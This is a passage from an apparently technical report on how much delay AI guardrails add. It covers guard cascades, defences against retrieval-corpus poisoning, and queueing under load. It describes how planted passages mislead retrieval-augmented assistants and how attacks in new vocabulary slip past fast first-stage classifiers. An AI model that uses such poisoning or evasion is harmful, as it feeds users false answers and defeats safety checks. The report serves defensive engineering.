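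- A concurrent guard runs on its own processor, scores each token while the model writes the next, and uses 23.7 per cent as much processor time as the model. That is 1.8 seconds of work per answer, but nearly all of it overlaps with the writing, so the employee waits only a few milliseconds longer.
- A cascade has a nearly free first stage and a blocking second check that takes 2 seconds of processor time on 5.5 per cent of requests. It uses an average of 0.11 seconds per answer, about a sixteenth as much, yet one request in 18 arrives 2 seconds late.

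These figures are illustrative, but ADTGuard shows a similar gap in practice. At two operations per parameter, it should add only about 0.2 per cent to the arithmetic for each token, but it increased response time by 12 per cent because the model had to wait for each check. A linear probe would also slow responses if the software handled its scores badly.

### The delay moves into the tail

A cascade also changes how the delay is spread across requests. The next table uses the same assumed times as before, 10 ms for the fast check and exactly 2 seconds for the slow one, and both checks are blocking. It shows percentiles of the delay added to each request, which can differ from the change in percentiles of total response time.

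| Added delay | Slow check on everything | Cascade, 5.5% escalated | Cascade, 4.5% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 2,000 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| P90 | 2,000 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| P95 | 2,000 ms | 2,010 ms | 10 ms |
| P99 | 2,000 ms | 2,010 ms | 2,010 ms |
| Mean | 2,000 ms | 120 ms | 100 ms |

When the system escalates 5.5 per cent of requests to the slow check, the other 94.5 per cent finish in 10 ms, so the slow check raises P95 and higher percentiles but not P50 or P90. If the operator raises the threshold so that only 4.5 per cent are escalated, P95 drops from 2 seconds to 10 ms, although only one request in a hundred is handled differently. A latency budget stated at P95 therefore gives the operator an incentive to escalate just under 5 per cent, regardless of what rate is best for safety.

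Real check times vary. If percentile *p* for all requests falls among the escalated ones, it corresponds to percentile (*p* − 94.5)/0.055 of the slow check's times. The overall P95 is only the 9th percentile of those times, and the overall P99 is the 82nd. Even the overall P99 can miss the slowest 18% of escalated requests, so the operator should report the delay for escalated requests separately.

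*COGNIT-Guard*'s live test shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a median of 39.47 ms and a P95 of 76.25 ms. Seven of the 130 queries (5.4%) were escalated, so the P95 falls at the edge of the escalated group.

### DoorDash's chat filter

DoorDash, the food delivery company, runs a cascade on chat messages between customers and couriers. People write these messages, but the timing problem is the same as with a language model's output because the system holds each message until it passes. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) explains how DoorDash's engineers built the cascade.

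The first version of DoorDash's system had three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90 per cent of messages, a fast language model examined the rest, and 0.2 per cent of all messages reached a slower and more precise model. With a third layer, the mean cost becomes *c*₁ + *s*₁*c*₂ + *s*₂*c*₃, where *s*₁ is 0.1 and *s*₂ is 0.002. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million of the system's data points to train a small model that replaced the first two layers. The small model answers in under 300 ms for most messages and handles 99.8 per cent of messages without the slower model. A flagged message can take up to 3 seconds.

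*SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk by Pereira with the same main title, gives somewhat different figures. DoorDash handles over 4 million chat messages a day. The small model had to respond in under 100 ms "at 90%", which presumably means at the 90th percentile. Calls to the language model take 2 to 10 seconds on average, and the cascade escalates "less than 10%" of messages.

The two escalation figures are compatible, since 0.2 per cent is less than 10, but they allow very different delays. The exact share escalated matters more here than the speed of the small model. At 0.2 per cent, about 8,000 of the 4 million daily messages would wait for the language model, and even the P99 would be fast. At close to 10 per cent, nearly 400,000 would wait, and the P95 would be several seconds.

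DoorDash's cascade is much faster than asking a language model about every message, which some of the company's business staff first suggested. That would have delayed all 4 million messages by several seconds. Incidents of verbal abuse fell by roughly 50 per cent after DoorDash introduced SafeChat. Other changes may have contributed to this before-and-after difference, but the filter evidently helped without sending every message through the slow model.

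### Attacks that never reach the slow check

A cascade can catch only the harmful requests that the fast check stops or escalates. If the fast check escalates a share *r*₁ of harmful requests and the slow check catches a share *r*₂ of those, the cascade catches a share *r*₁*r*₂ of all harmful requests. If *r*₁ is 90 per cent and *r*₂ is 95 per cent, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent, which is less than either check would catch on its own. A perfect slow check would raise this only to 90 per cent.

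*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes GuardChain, a cascade that starts with fixed patterns, then uses a classifier that weighs words and fragments of words, and ends with a small neural network on a graphics processor. On prompts from sources similar to its training data, the classifier settled 80 per cent by itself with little loss of accuracy. The full cascade cost up to five times less than running the neural network on every prompt, which matches the formula when *c*₁ is tiny and *s* is a fifth.

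The classifier confidently judged 72 per cent of attacks from five unfamiliar sources to be harmless, so they never reached the neural network. It gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so it treats an attack in new vocabulary as an ordinary prompt rather than a doubtful one. Majhi and colleagues also report that escalating 20 per cent of the unfamiliar prompts raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, which is still poor. The higher score must come from a different setting of the cascade, because missing 72 per cent of attacks limits F1 to about 0.44.

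DoorDash had a similar failure in production. The small model classified abusive messages written in abbreviations as safe, so they never reached the language model, which might have understood them. Staff learned of the problem from complaints and retrained the small model with examples. By the time of the talk, the small model was in its ninth version.

Lowering the escalation threshold helps if the first check gives harmful requests at least slightly higher scores than harmless ones. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) illustrates this with a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. The usual threshold of 0.50 misses every failure, while a threshold of 0.30 catches them all without false alarms. Scores overlap in practice, so a lower threshold also sends more harmless requests to the slow check. This is less of a problem in a cascade than with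 a single guard, because the first check's false alarms lead to a delay instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues chose a first-stage threshold for their two-classifier cascade that flagged the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted that about a tenth of all traffic would go to the second stage.

A lower threshold would not have caught most of the attacks that GuardChain's classifier passed with confidence. An operator can look for such misses by running the slow check on a random sample of passed requests in the background, so that users don't have to wait for the result.

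### Harmless users who wait

Pereira argues that the 3-second wait is acceptable because it affects only messages that could turn out to be unsafe. But most of the people who wait may have done nothing wrong, and judging by Anthropic's figures, this appears to be true of its system. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic and the system refused 0.05 per cent, so it cleared roughly 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. Some of those may have been attacks that it missed, but on ordinary traffic nearly all must have been harmless.

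How much the delay to wrongly flagged users matters depends on the alternative. If the slow check ran on every request, these users would wait 2,000 ms instead of 2,010, and everyone else would wait too. If the operator relied on the cheap check alone, their requests would be refused. A chemistry teacher with an innocent question about toxic gases would presumably prefer a two-second delay to a refusal. The delay is harder to justify when a single guard is both accurate and fast. A guard that takes 25 ms on every request would save the teacher almost two seconds compared with the cascade, and hardly anyone else would notice the difference.

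Escalation depends partly on a request's subject matter, so the delay can fall repeatedly on the same people. If escalations were spread at random, a user would have a 36 per cent chance of meeting at least one in an eight-turn conversation. If they all came from a tenth of users, who sent a tenth of the requests, those users would wait on 55 per cent of their requests and the rest would never wait. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists probably wait more than most users in a system of this kind.

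Running the slow check while the model keeps writing would remove much of this delay. If a probe flags an answer partway through and a 500 ms check then clears it, the user sees a half-second pause, but the answer still finishes on time. This helps less when the slow check begins before the first word or takes longer than the rest of the answer.

Better training can make the fast check escalate fewer harmless requests. *COGNIT-Guard* tests a 322-million-parameter model on 238 legitimate questions that contain alarming terms, such as whether posting a radical slogan is a crime. Training the model on questions of this kind reduced the number it flagged from 85 to one. Without that training, a cascade with this model as its first stage would have made more than a third of these users wait for the slow check.

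## Filtering, re-ranking and rewriting in retrieval-augmented assistants

In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants false text in the documents an assistant searches, which avoids the need to get a harmful question past an input check. For example, someone who can edit a staff handbook could add a false leave policy, worded so that the search retrieves it, and the model would then repeat it to every employee who asks. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites earlier work in which over 90 per cent of attacks succeeded with five planted passages per question.

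The delay a defence adds depends heavily on the computation it requires. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) timed a defence that mostly does arithmetic on embeddings and took 5.3 ms of a 1,912 ms query. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that has the main language model answer each question six times, running it again for every document. They concede that this may be too slow where latency is critical.

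*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act during retrieval, re-ranking or generation, or afterwards to trace an attack to its source. For latency, counting model calls is more useful. In the table below, *k* is the number of documents a defence examines, *r* is the time a re-ranker takes to score one document, and *G* is the time the main model takes to read the prompt and write an answer. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the filter.

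| Defence | Extra work | Added time if nothing overlaps | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding or rule filter | No language-model calls | *a* + *bk*, or *a* + *bk*² if it compares documents with each other | All documents |
| Re-ranker | *k* scoring passes | *kr* | All passes, in batches |
| Isolation | *k* answers instead of one | (*k* − 1)*G* | All answers |
| Leave-one-out | *k* + 1 answers instead of one | *kG* | All answers |
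| Rewriting | One more answer | *G* | Nothing, because it needs the first answer |

Filters and re-rankers can't easily run in parallel with the main model because they change its prompt. If a filter drops the second passage after the model has started processing the prompt, the server can reuse only the computation for the text before that passage.

### Filters that call no language model

Apurba and colleagues' system classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of nine kinds of attack. It shows a language model five labeled records of similar past traffic. In the poisoning test, the attacker copies records of real attacks into the database and labels them harmless.

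The defence gives each record up to three penalties. One applies if its embedding is too far from the query's, one if the embedding fits another category better than the label, and one if the text resembles an injected instruction. The software subtracts the penalties from the record's search score and reorders the records. On an Nvidia T4, the average times were:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Embedding the query | 35.2 ms |
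| Search | 5.3 ms |
| Defence | 5.3 ms |
| Language model | 1,866 ms |
| Whole query | 1,912 ms |

The paper gives about 5 to 35 ms for the first three stages, but the 35 ms is for the embedding, which an undefended system also needs. The defence accounts for 0.3 per cent of the query time.

The researchers timed the system only with the defence on, using 100 queries in each of three runs and no poisoned records in the database. The stage time is still a reasonable estimate of the overhead, because the defence runs between the search and the model and doesn't change the number of records in the prompt. An unpaired comparison of response times would probably have missed a delay this small, since the average query time had a standard deviation of 136 ms across the three runs.

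The percentage is small partly because the model is slow, taking nearly two seconds to write at most 32 tokens on this modest processor. If the model took 200 ms, the same defence would account for about 2 per cent of the query time.

The defence also gave little protection in this test. When the attacker added poisoned records equal to 10 per cent of the database, the system's F1 was 0.225 without the defence and 0.216 with it. At 30 per cent, the scores were 0.167 and 0.154. Apurba and colleagues report that the defended system kept 57 per cent of its clean score at the highest poisoning rate, but the undefended system kept about 62 per cent.

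*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides much better protection with a filter that also avoids language-model calls. Planted passages tend to resemble one another because they all support the same false answer, so GuardRAG looks for groups of similar passages. It fetches ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by the distances between their embeddings. It then removes the most suspicious group of three or more passages, treating groups as more suspicious if they are large, tightly packed and close to the question.

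Jiao and colleagues timed GuardRAG and three other defences on two Nvidia RTX 4090s. The last column shows how often attacks succeeded on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that need facts from several documents. In these tests, the attacker planted five passages per question and Llama-2-13B wrote the answers.

| Defence | Time per query | Language-model tokens per query | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
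| None | not timed | not given | 77% |
| InstructRAG | 1.638 s | 1,466 | 80% |
| GuardRAG | 7.715 s | 408 | 6% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11.301 s | 1,979 | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 11.983 s | 1,476 | 62% |

InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the documents support its answer, was the fastest by far but gave no protection against this attack. GuardRAG was faster than the other two and stopped most attacks. The table doesn't include a time for undefended RAG, so it doesn't show how much delay any of the four adds.

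GuardRAG's 7.7 seconds is also hard to explain. Ten passages have only 45 pairwise distances, so grouping them should take milliseconds, and InstructRAG completes a query in 1.6 seconds while processing more than three times as many tokens. The paper doesn't break the time down. Slow search or unoptimised code could account for most of it, so 7.7 seconds is a poor guide to how long this kind of filter has to take.

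### Re-rankers and other scoring passes

A re-ranker reads the question and one document together and returns a score. With a small model on a graphics processor, this can take one or two milliseconds per document. *RAGMark* (2026) measured about 7 ms for one document and 24 ms for ten, which fits a fixed overhead of 5 ms plus 1.9 ms per document. In *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), scoring 200 candidates on an RTX 4090 took a median of 286 ms, or 1.4 ms each.

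Larger re-rankers take longer. *ConvMemory v2* (2026) reports 12 ms for its own re-ranker and 80 ms for a larger one, both tested on the same ten documents with an RTX 4080 SUPER. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) describes an assistant that re-ranks 50 candidates. One very accurate re-ranker averaged over 2.5 seconds per query, which was too slow for this assistant. The lighter ones ranked noticeably less well.

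General-purpose language models are slower at re-ranking than dedicated models. *MemReranker* (2026) measured an average of 1,549 ms for GPT-4o-mini and 241 ms for BGE-Reranker-v2-m3, a dedicated re-ranker. A re-ranker that reasons before scoring can be too slow to use in a live assistant. *RAGtifier* (2025) rejected one, Rank-R1, because it could take up to 100 seconds on a single query.

*ShopEase* (2026) compares a customer-support assistant with and without a re-ranker. The re-ranker raised the median retrieval time from 40 to 112 ms and the mean from 42 to 142 ms. The slowest retrieval went from a third of a second to 15.2 seconds, perhaps because one request had to wait for the model to load. The assistant didn't classify policy questions any better with the re-ranker.

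All these re-rankers score pages for relevance, not safety. A planted page about parental leave is highly relevant to a question about parental leave, so an ordinary re-ranker may move it up the list. A re-ranker meant to catch poisoned pages has to use a criterion other than relevance.

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for fragile matches. An attacker who tunes a passage to match a question often relies on a few features of the text. ProGRank randomly masks parts of each passage, or parts of the embedding model's computation, and measures how the match responds to small changes in the model's weights. It ranks a passage lower if that response varies a lot between repeats. With 20 repeats and 50 candidate passages, it makes 1,000 passes through the embedding model for each question, so its overhead is 20*kr* rather than *kr*.

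Yin and colleagues measured end-to-end latency for ProGRank and three other defences. The others are GRADA, which re-ranks passages using a graph of their similarities, GMTP, which looks for improbable words, and the layered RAGuard, an earlier version of the leave-one-out system by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues. The times and attack success rates in the table are averages over three sets of questions, and F1 is for HotpotQA with no attack.

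| Defence | Time per query | Successful attacks | F1 without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not timed | 79% | 0.44 |
| GRADA | 0.90 s | 6% | 0.25 |
| ProGRank | 4.73 s | 1% | 0.30 |
| GMTP | 14.60 s | 6% | 0.30 |
| Layered RAGuard | 118.17 s | 35% | 0.43 |

The table again doesn't list a time for the undefended assistant, but it was probably less than 0.90 seconds, since GRADA's time includes writing the answer. If so, ProGRank added at least 3.8 seconds. Yin and colleagues suggest reducing this overhead by testing only the highest-scoring candidates, the only ones that could reach the prompt.

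GRADA stopped nearly as many attacks in a fifth of the time, but both re-rankers noticeably worsened answers to ordinary HotpotQA questions. The effect was smaller, and sometimes positive, on the other two question sets.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated defence that is also called RAGuard. It fetches 15 passages rather than five, splits each in half and uses GPT-2, a small and old language model, to measure each half's perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts the text. It removes a passage if either half's perplexity is unusually high, if the two halves' perplexities differ too much, or if the passage matches the question suspiciously well. The best five remaining passages go into the prompt, and the main model doesn't have to generate any extra answers.

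This defence makes 30 short GPT-2 passes per question. Cheng and colleagues compared its running time with an undefended system's and described the added time only as "slight". Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the filter and measured 487 ms per query on a desktop CPU. A GPU would be much faster, so both descriptions could be accurate.

Much of this work could happen before anyone asks a question. A passage's perplexity doesn't depend on the question, so the software could calculate it once, when the passage enters the database. The same is true of two of the three penalties in Apurba and colleagues' defence, and only the comparison with the question would have to be made afterwards. Calculating scores in advance would suit a staff handbook, which rarely changes, but wouldn't help an assistant that searches the live web. It also wouldn't work for a re-ranker, whose scores always depend on the question.

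### When a shorter prompt repays the delay

A filter that drops documents gives the model less to read. If the filter takes *g* and drops *m* passages of *L* tokens each, and the model needs *p* to read one token, then

added delay to the first word = *g* − *mLp*

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav measured about 33 ms per 1,000 tokens for a 7B model on an H100. At that rate, dropping a 200-token passage saves 6.6 ms, so a 5.3 ms filter would save more time than it adds if it dropped one such passage. A 100 ms re-ranker would need to drop more than 15.

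The savings can be larger on slower hardware or with longer documents. In *RAGMark*, re-ranking ten documents took about 24 ms, but it let the system filter them before generation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, time to first token fell by 49 per cent and decode time fell from 204 to 128 ms. The 76 ms saved in decode alone was about three times the time spent re-ranking. A shorter prompt speeds up decode because the model reads its stored computations for the whole prompt each time it generates a token.

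Most of the security defences don't get this benefit because they don't shorten the prompt. Apurba and colleagues' system reorders its five records without removing any. Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard removes passages from a pool of 15 but normally still passes five to the model.

GuardRAG can lengthen the prompt, which then takes the model longer to process. With no attack, it removed an average of 0.34 near-duplicates and 0.80 other passages from the ten it fetched, leaving 8.86. The standard assistant in the same paper uses five, so GuardRAG adds nearly four passages on average. It shortens the prompt slightly if the assistant already uses ten.

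### Answering the same question several times

Some defences test how each document affects the answer. RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately from each document, then combines the answers by a vote, so a single planted page gets only one vote. With five documents, the model writes five answers instead of one.

The five answers can be generated at the same time, and each prompt is short because it contains only one document. Given enough computing power, they could all be ready slightly sooner than a single answer based on all five documents. But the assistant can't stream its response, because the user can't read anything until the slowest answer is finished.

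The layered RAGuard leaves out one document at a time. Its first layer is a search model trained to rank poisoned passages lower, which needn't add any delay. The second layer works like this:

1. The main model answers using all *k* documents.
2. It answers *k* more times, each time without one of the documents.
3. The software measures how much the answer changes when each document is missing, and whether the model becomes less uncertain.
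4. If one document stands out, the software discards it.

With five documents, the model writes six answers. If the software discards one document, the model doesn't need to write a seventh, because it has already written an answer without that document.

In a test where 10 per cent of the documents were poisoned, attacks succeeded on 10.1 per cent of questions with an ordinary search model and 7.2 per cent with the specially trained one. Adding the leave-one-out check reduced both rates to zero. Kumar and colleagues report that the check takes six model calls instead of one, but they give no times in seconds.

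Kumar and colleagues propose three ways to reduce the wait, the first of which is batching. The leave-one-out answers don't depend on each other, so a server can generate them together. The researchers estimate that this cuts the wait to roughly that of two answers. This works on a company's own hardware. A company that rents a model can send the requests at the same time, but it still pays for all six.

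The second is early stopping, which skips the remaining answers once one document looks clearly suspicious. This speeds up only questions that retrieve such a document. A harmless question with five harmless documents usually doesn't trigger early stopping, so it still needs all six answers. Early stopping also saves little when combined with batching, because a server that generates every answer at once has few left to skip.

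The third is to test a random half of the documents, which for five documents means testing three and writing four answers. If one of the five is poisoned, the sample has a 40 per cent chance of missing it. Kumar and colleagues haven't measured the effect on accuracy.

None of these changes fixes the method's main weakness. If two planted pages give the same false leave policy, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither stands out. The main tests put at most one poisoned document in each prompt. The researchers propose repeating the process after each removal, but removing two documents from five would require generating up to ten answers, and they haven't tested how well repeating it works.

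Yin and colleagues' version of the PoisonedRAG attack planted five passages per question and still succeeded 28 to 38 per cent of the time against the layered RAGuard. RAGuard was the slowest and least protective of the four defences, although it barely affected answers when there was no attack.

The leave-one-out defence took 118 seconds, but generating six answers should have taken about 5.4 seconds at most, since GRADA took 0.90 seconds including its answer. The defence may have tested many more than five documents in that experiment, or the code may have been slow, so the method itself doesn't necessarily take two minutes.

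### Writing the answer again

When an output check finds a problem, the system can have the model rewrite its answer instead of refusing. The model writes the second version using the documents, the first answer and a note about what to fix. The first answer, the check and the rewrite can't overlap, because the model needs the first answer before it can correct it.

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Jiao and colleagues timed an answer rewriter, so the added latency has to be estimated. The handbook assistant finishes its 150-token answer after 7,835 ms. If it then takes 200 ms to read the new prompt and 7,450 ms to write a second answer of the same length, it finishes at 15,485 ms. The second answer can stream, so the employee sees the first corrected word after about eight seconds. If the second answer also needs a check, she may have to wait until it is complete.

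Rewriting only the faulty answers greatly reduces the average delay. If 2 per cent need rewriting, this adds about 0.15 seconds on average. But if the check needs the whole answer, all users lose streaming, including those whose answers need no rewrite.

A smaller correction takes less time. Replacing one 20-token sentence would take about a second at 50 ms per token, and a fixed rule can mask a phone number without calling a model.

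Some systems instead have a language model rephrase the question before the search, in the hope that planted passages will no longer match it. Rephrasing a 15-token question would take about 0.75 seconds at 50 ms per token. Cheng and colleagues tested this defence and found that it gave little protection. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the assistant answered between 18 and 29 per cent of questions correctly with rephrasing, compared with none when undefended and at least 97 per cent with their own filter.

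Rewriting the fetched documents to remove hidden instructions would take much longer, because documents are longer than questions. At the same speed, a 200-token passage takes ten seconds to rewrite, even if the model rewrites all five passages at once. For a handbook, it would make more sense to rewrite each page when someone adds it.

### A two-second query with each defence

Suppose an undefended assistant takes 2 seconds to answer a question: 100 ms to search, 300 ms to read the prompt and 1,600 ms to write the answer. The prompt contains five passages that take 50 ms each to read, and the rest takes 50 ms. The filter takes 5 ms, as in Apurba and colleagues' system, and the re-ranker takes 100 ms, about the average increase in *ShopEase*. These illustrative figures leave out the time needed to compare or combine answers.

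| Defence | First visible word | End of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 s | 2.00 s |
| Filter | 0.41 s | 2.01 s |
| Re-ranker | 0.50 s | 2.10 s |
| Isolation, one answer at a time | 8.60 s | 8.60 s |
| Isolation, all answers at once | 1.80 s | 1.80 s |
| Leave-one-out, one answer at a time | 11.25 s | 11.25 s |
| Leave-one-out, in two rounds | 3.85 s | 3.85 s |
| Leave-one-out, all answers at once | 2.00 s | 2.00 s |
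| Rewriting every answer | 2.30 s | 3.90 s |

If the filter or the re-ranker dropped two passages, the model would start writing 100 ms sooner. The filtered answer would then finish at about 1.91 seconds, earlier than with no defence, and the re-ranked answer at exactly 2 seconds.

Generating all the answers at once avoids delaying the end of the response, but it still delays the start. With leave-one-out, the answer is still complete after 2 seconds, but the user sees no text until then, instead of seeing the first text after 0.4 seconds. This assumes that the server can generate six answers as quickly as one.

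Rewriting is the only one of these defences that always requires generating a second answer. The server may be able to reuse its earlier processing of the prompt, which would save up to 300 ms here, but the remaining 1.6 seconds depends on the length of the new answer.

### Fast filters that remove good documents

A fast filter can still make the assistant worse by removing documents the assistant needs. Kumar and Sahaym looked at 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. Twelve didn't report a false positive rate at the setting the defence would use in practice, so readers can't tell how many harmless documents it would throw away.

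Kumar and Sahaym also measured both speed and false positives for a range of filters. They ran all of them on the same desktop processor, without a graphics card, and timed only the filter. The false positive rates come from tests on four document collections:

| Filter | Time per query | Good documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| DRS, which looks for unusual embeddings | 0.37 ms | 10.3% |
| Duplicate check | 0.42 ms | 3.9% |
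| RAGDefender, which groups similar passages | 19 ms | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 125 ms | 24.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard | 487 ms | 9.8% |
| Perplexity limit | 503 ms | 0.3% |
| Contradiction check | 7,258 ms | 42.0% |

The slowest filter took nearly 20,000 times as long as the fastest and removed the most good documents. It uses a model to look for contradictions between documents, so its work grows with the number of pairs, from 45 for 10 documents to 190 for 20.

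These errors matter most when only one document has the answer. If a single handbook passage gives the length of parental leave, a filter that removes 24.4 per cent of good documents would lose that passage about a quarter of the time, and the employee would get a quick answer based on the wrong pages. GuardRAG can also remove harmless passages that repeat each other, so it could mistake a handbook that explains the same leave policy on several pages for a coordinated attack. In a test that added reworded copies of correct passages, it removed 36 per cent of the good documents, and accuracy fell from 90 to 72 per cent.

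A low false positive rate isn't enough either. The perplexity limit removed almost no good documents, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's own planted passages for Natural Questions, a public set of search queries. Those passages are fluent, so their perplexity under GPT-2 stays below the limit.

Some published detection rates also depend on an easy clue. The PoisonedRAG software starts every planted passage with the user's exact question, so the passage matches the question unusually well. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the search still fetched 93 per cent of the passages, but the share that Cheng and colleagues' filter missed rose from 19 to 76 per cent. An operator who chose this filter for its speed and published accuracy would add its delay to every question and still miss most of these altered passages.

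## Heavy traffic and several checks per request

Researchers often time a guardrail on an idle machine, one request at a time, as in the tests of *Reflex-Guard*. In production many requests arrive together, and the evidence on how much this slows a guard is mixed. Lenin and colleagues found that HaloGuard took only 7 per cent longer to score one token from each of 64 answers than to score one token from a single answer. *BACGUARD* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Its guard blocks web requests for data that the user has no right to see, and sends some requests to a language model, which is slower. With 300 concurrent requests, a tenth of them sent to the model, throughput fell from 232 requests a second without the guard to 42 with it.

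These results are consistent because a guard's delay under load depends on how close it is to capacity and how much of its work it can do in parallel.

### How a 20 ms check can take 200 ms

The simplest queueing model has one server that handles one request at a time. If the server can complete μ requests a second and λ requests arrive each second, then

mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

This covers the wait in the queue as well as the check itself. A check that averages 20 ms on an idle machine has μ = 50, which gives these times:

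| Requests per second | Share of time the guard is busy | Mean time | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0% | 20 ms | 92 ms |
| 25 | 50% | 40 ms | 184 ms |
| 40 | 80% | 100 ms | 461 ms |
| 45 | 90% | 200 ms | 921 ms |
| 49 | 98% | 1,000 ms | 4,605 ms |

At 50 requests a second or more, the queue grows without limit. *Vesta* (2026), which describes a scheduler for language-model servers, uses the same queueing model to explain why delay rises steeply near full capacity.

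The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody leaves the queue, and that check times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) drops the last assumption and uses a standard formula that works for any spread of times. With *S* for the time one check takes and E for an average,

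mean wait = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − λE[*S*]))

Squaring gives long checks a disproportionate weight. The next table applies this formula to three guards that all average 20 ms when idle:

| Check times | Mean at 25 requests a second | Mean at 45 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 ms | 30 ms | 110 ms |
| Exponential | 40 ms | 200 ms |
| 10 ms for 99% of requests, 1,010 ms for the rest | 278 ms | 2,338 ms |

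A guard that outputs one token and reads prompts of similar length is close to the first row. The last row resembles a cascade that runs both its checks on the same worker. At 25 requests a second, a harmless request that needs only 10 ms of checking waits an average of 258 ms in the queue, mostly because of slow checks on other requests. The operator can avoid this by giving the slow check its own worker. Limiting a reasoning guard's output length also helps. *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (2024) shows that a very small fraction of long outputs can greatly increase the queueing delay, and that capping output length reduces it.

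In *BACGUARD*'s test, most fast requests evidently didn't wait behind slow ones. The overall median latency was 27.7 ms, although requests sent to the language model took a median of about 2 seconds and pushed both the P95 and the P99 to nearly that level. The drop in throughput may therefore overstate the slowdown for most users. If the test was a single batch of 300 requests, it finished in about 1.3 seconds without the guard and 7.1 seconds with it, and the last few slow requests could account for much of the 7.1 seconds.

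### Processing several requests together

Language-model servers don't handle one request at a time. They use continuous batching, in which each pass through the model processes tokens from several requests. New requests can join at the start of the next pass, and finished ones leave without waiting for the others. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, model the time for a pass with *X* requests as

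*T* = α + *X*δ

where α is a fixed cost, such as loading the model's weights from memory, and δ is the extra time per request. At light to moderate load on an H100, the full model predicted mean TTFT with an average error of 14 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Suppose a guard has α = 18 ms and δ = 2 ms. One request takes 20 ms, but a batch of ten takes 38 ms, so the guard can complete about 263 requests a second instead of 50. This explains how the guard that Pal and colleagues tested kept its median latency at about 25 ms with 50 calls a second, a rate at which the one-at-a-time model predicts a queue that grows without limit.

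The gain from batching depends on δ. For HaloGuard, δ is about 0.02 ms, because each answer adds a single new token to the pass. A guard that processes a whole prompt needs far more computation per request. A 7B model on an H100 was measured at 33 ms per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, ten uncached 1,000-token prompts would take about a third of a second, however the server grouped them. HaloGuard's nearly flat times therefore don't apply to an input guard that processes long prompts or retrieved documents.

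Batching can also add delay when traffic is light. If a server waits for eight requests before it starts, and ten arrive each second, the first one waits an average of 700 ms for the other seven. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) shows that mean latency under this policy is U-shaped as traffic increases. Requests wait for the batch to fill when traffic is light and for earlier batches to finish when it is heavy. A time limit on filling the batch fixes the delay in light traffic, and continuous batching avoids it.

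### Bursts and the edge of capacity

Real traffic is less even than these models assume. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes sudden spikes followed by lulls. Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day record of Azure's OpenAI services in which burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. They warn that their predictions are too optimistic for such traffic, and that the error grows as the server nears capacity.

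*EAServe* (2026) measured how variation in the gaps between requests affects latency on a server for a model that handles images and text, at an average of two requests a second. The 99th-percentile time to first token (P99 TTFT) was 10.2 seconds with random arrivals, 16.5 seconds when the gaps were twice as variable, and 6.7 seconds when they were half as variable. A load test that sends requests at regular intervals will therefore make a guard look faster than it will be in use.

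Latency can rise abruptly near capacity. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) tested a language model without a guard on an Nvidia A100. The median TTFT was 91 ms with 200 simultaneous users, 12 seconds with 500 and 18.5 seconds with 1,000. The tests didn't cover loads between 200 and 500 users, so the capacity limit could be anywhere in that range. An operator who had measured only up to 200 users would have had no warning of the increase.

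A load test can also fail to create heavy traffic. An early version of the test software in *SLO-Guard* (2026) had a setting for concurrent requests but sent each one only after receiving the previous reply. Each request took about 2.5 seconds, and a batch took 12.5 seconds. After the researchers fixed the software, comparable batches finished in 4.1 seconds, but individual requests had higher and more variable latency.

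### Checks in series and in parallel

If checks run one after another, their times add up. Gaikwad's example stack takes 56 ms for a request that passes all four checks and 14 ms for one that the input checks block, because the model and both output checks do not run. If the input checks blocked 5 per cent of requests, the mean would fall only to 0.95 × 56 + 0.05 × 14 = 53.9 ms, and harmless users would still wait the full 56 ms.

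Running checks in parallel helps those users more. In the same stack, the two input checks would take 12 ms instead of 14, and the two output checks 34 ms instead of 42, for a total of 46 ms. The slowest check in each group sets the delay, so speeding up the 2 ms filter would not reduce it. A request that the filter blocks would also use the classifier, because both start together, but it would still not reach the model or the output checks.

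Parallel checks have a worse tail than any one of them alone. Each check exceeds its own P99 on 1 per cent of requests. If *n* checks are independent, the share of requests that meet at least one such delay is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

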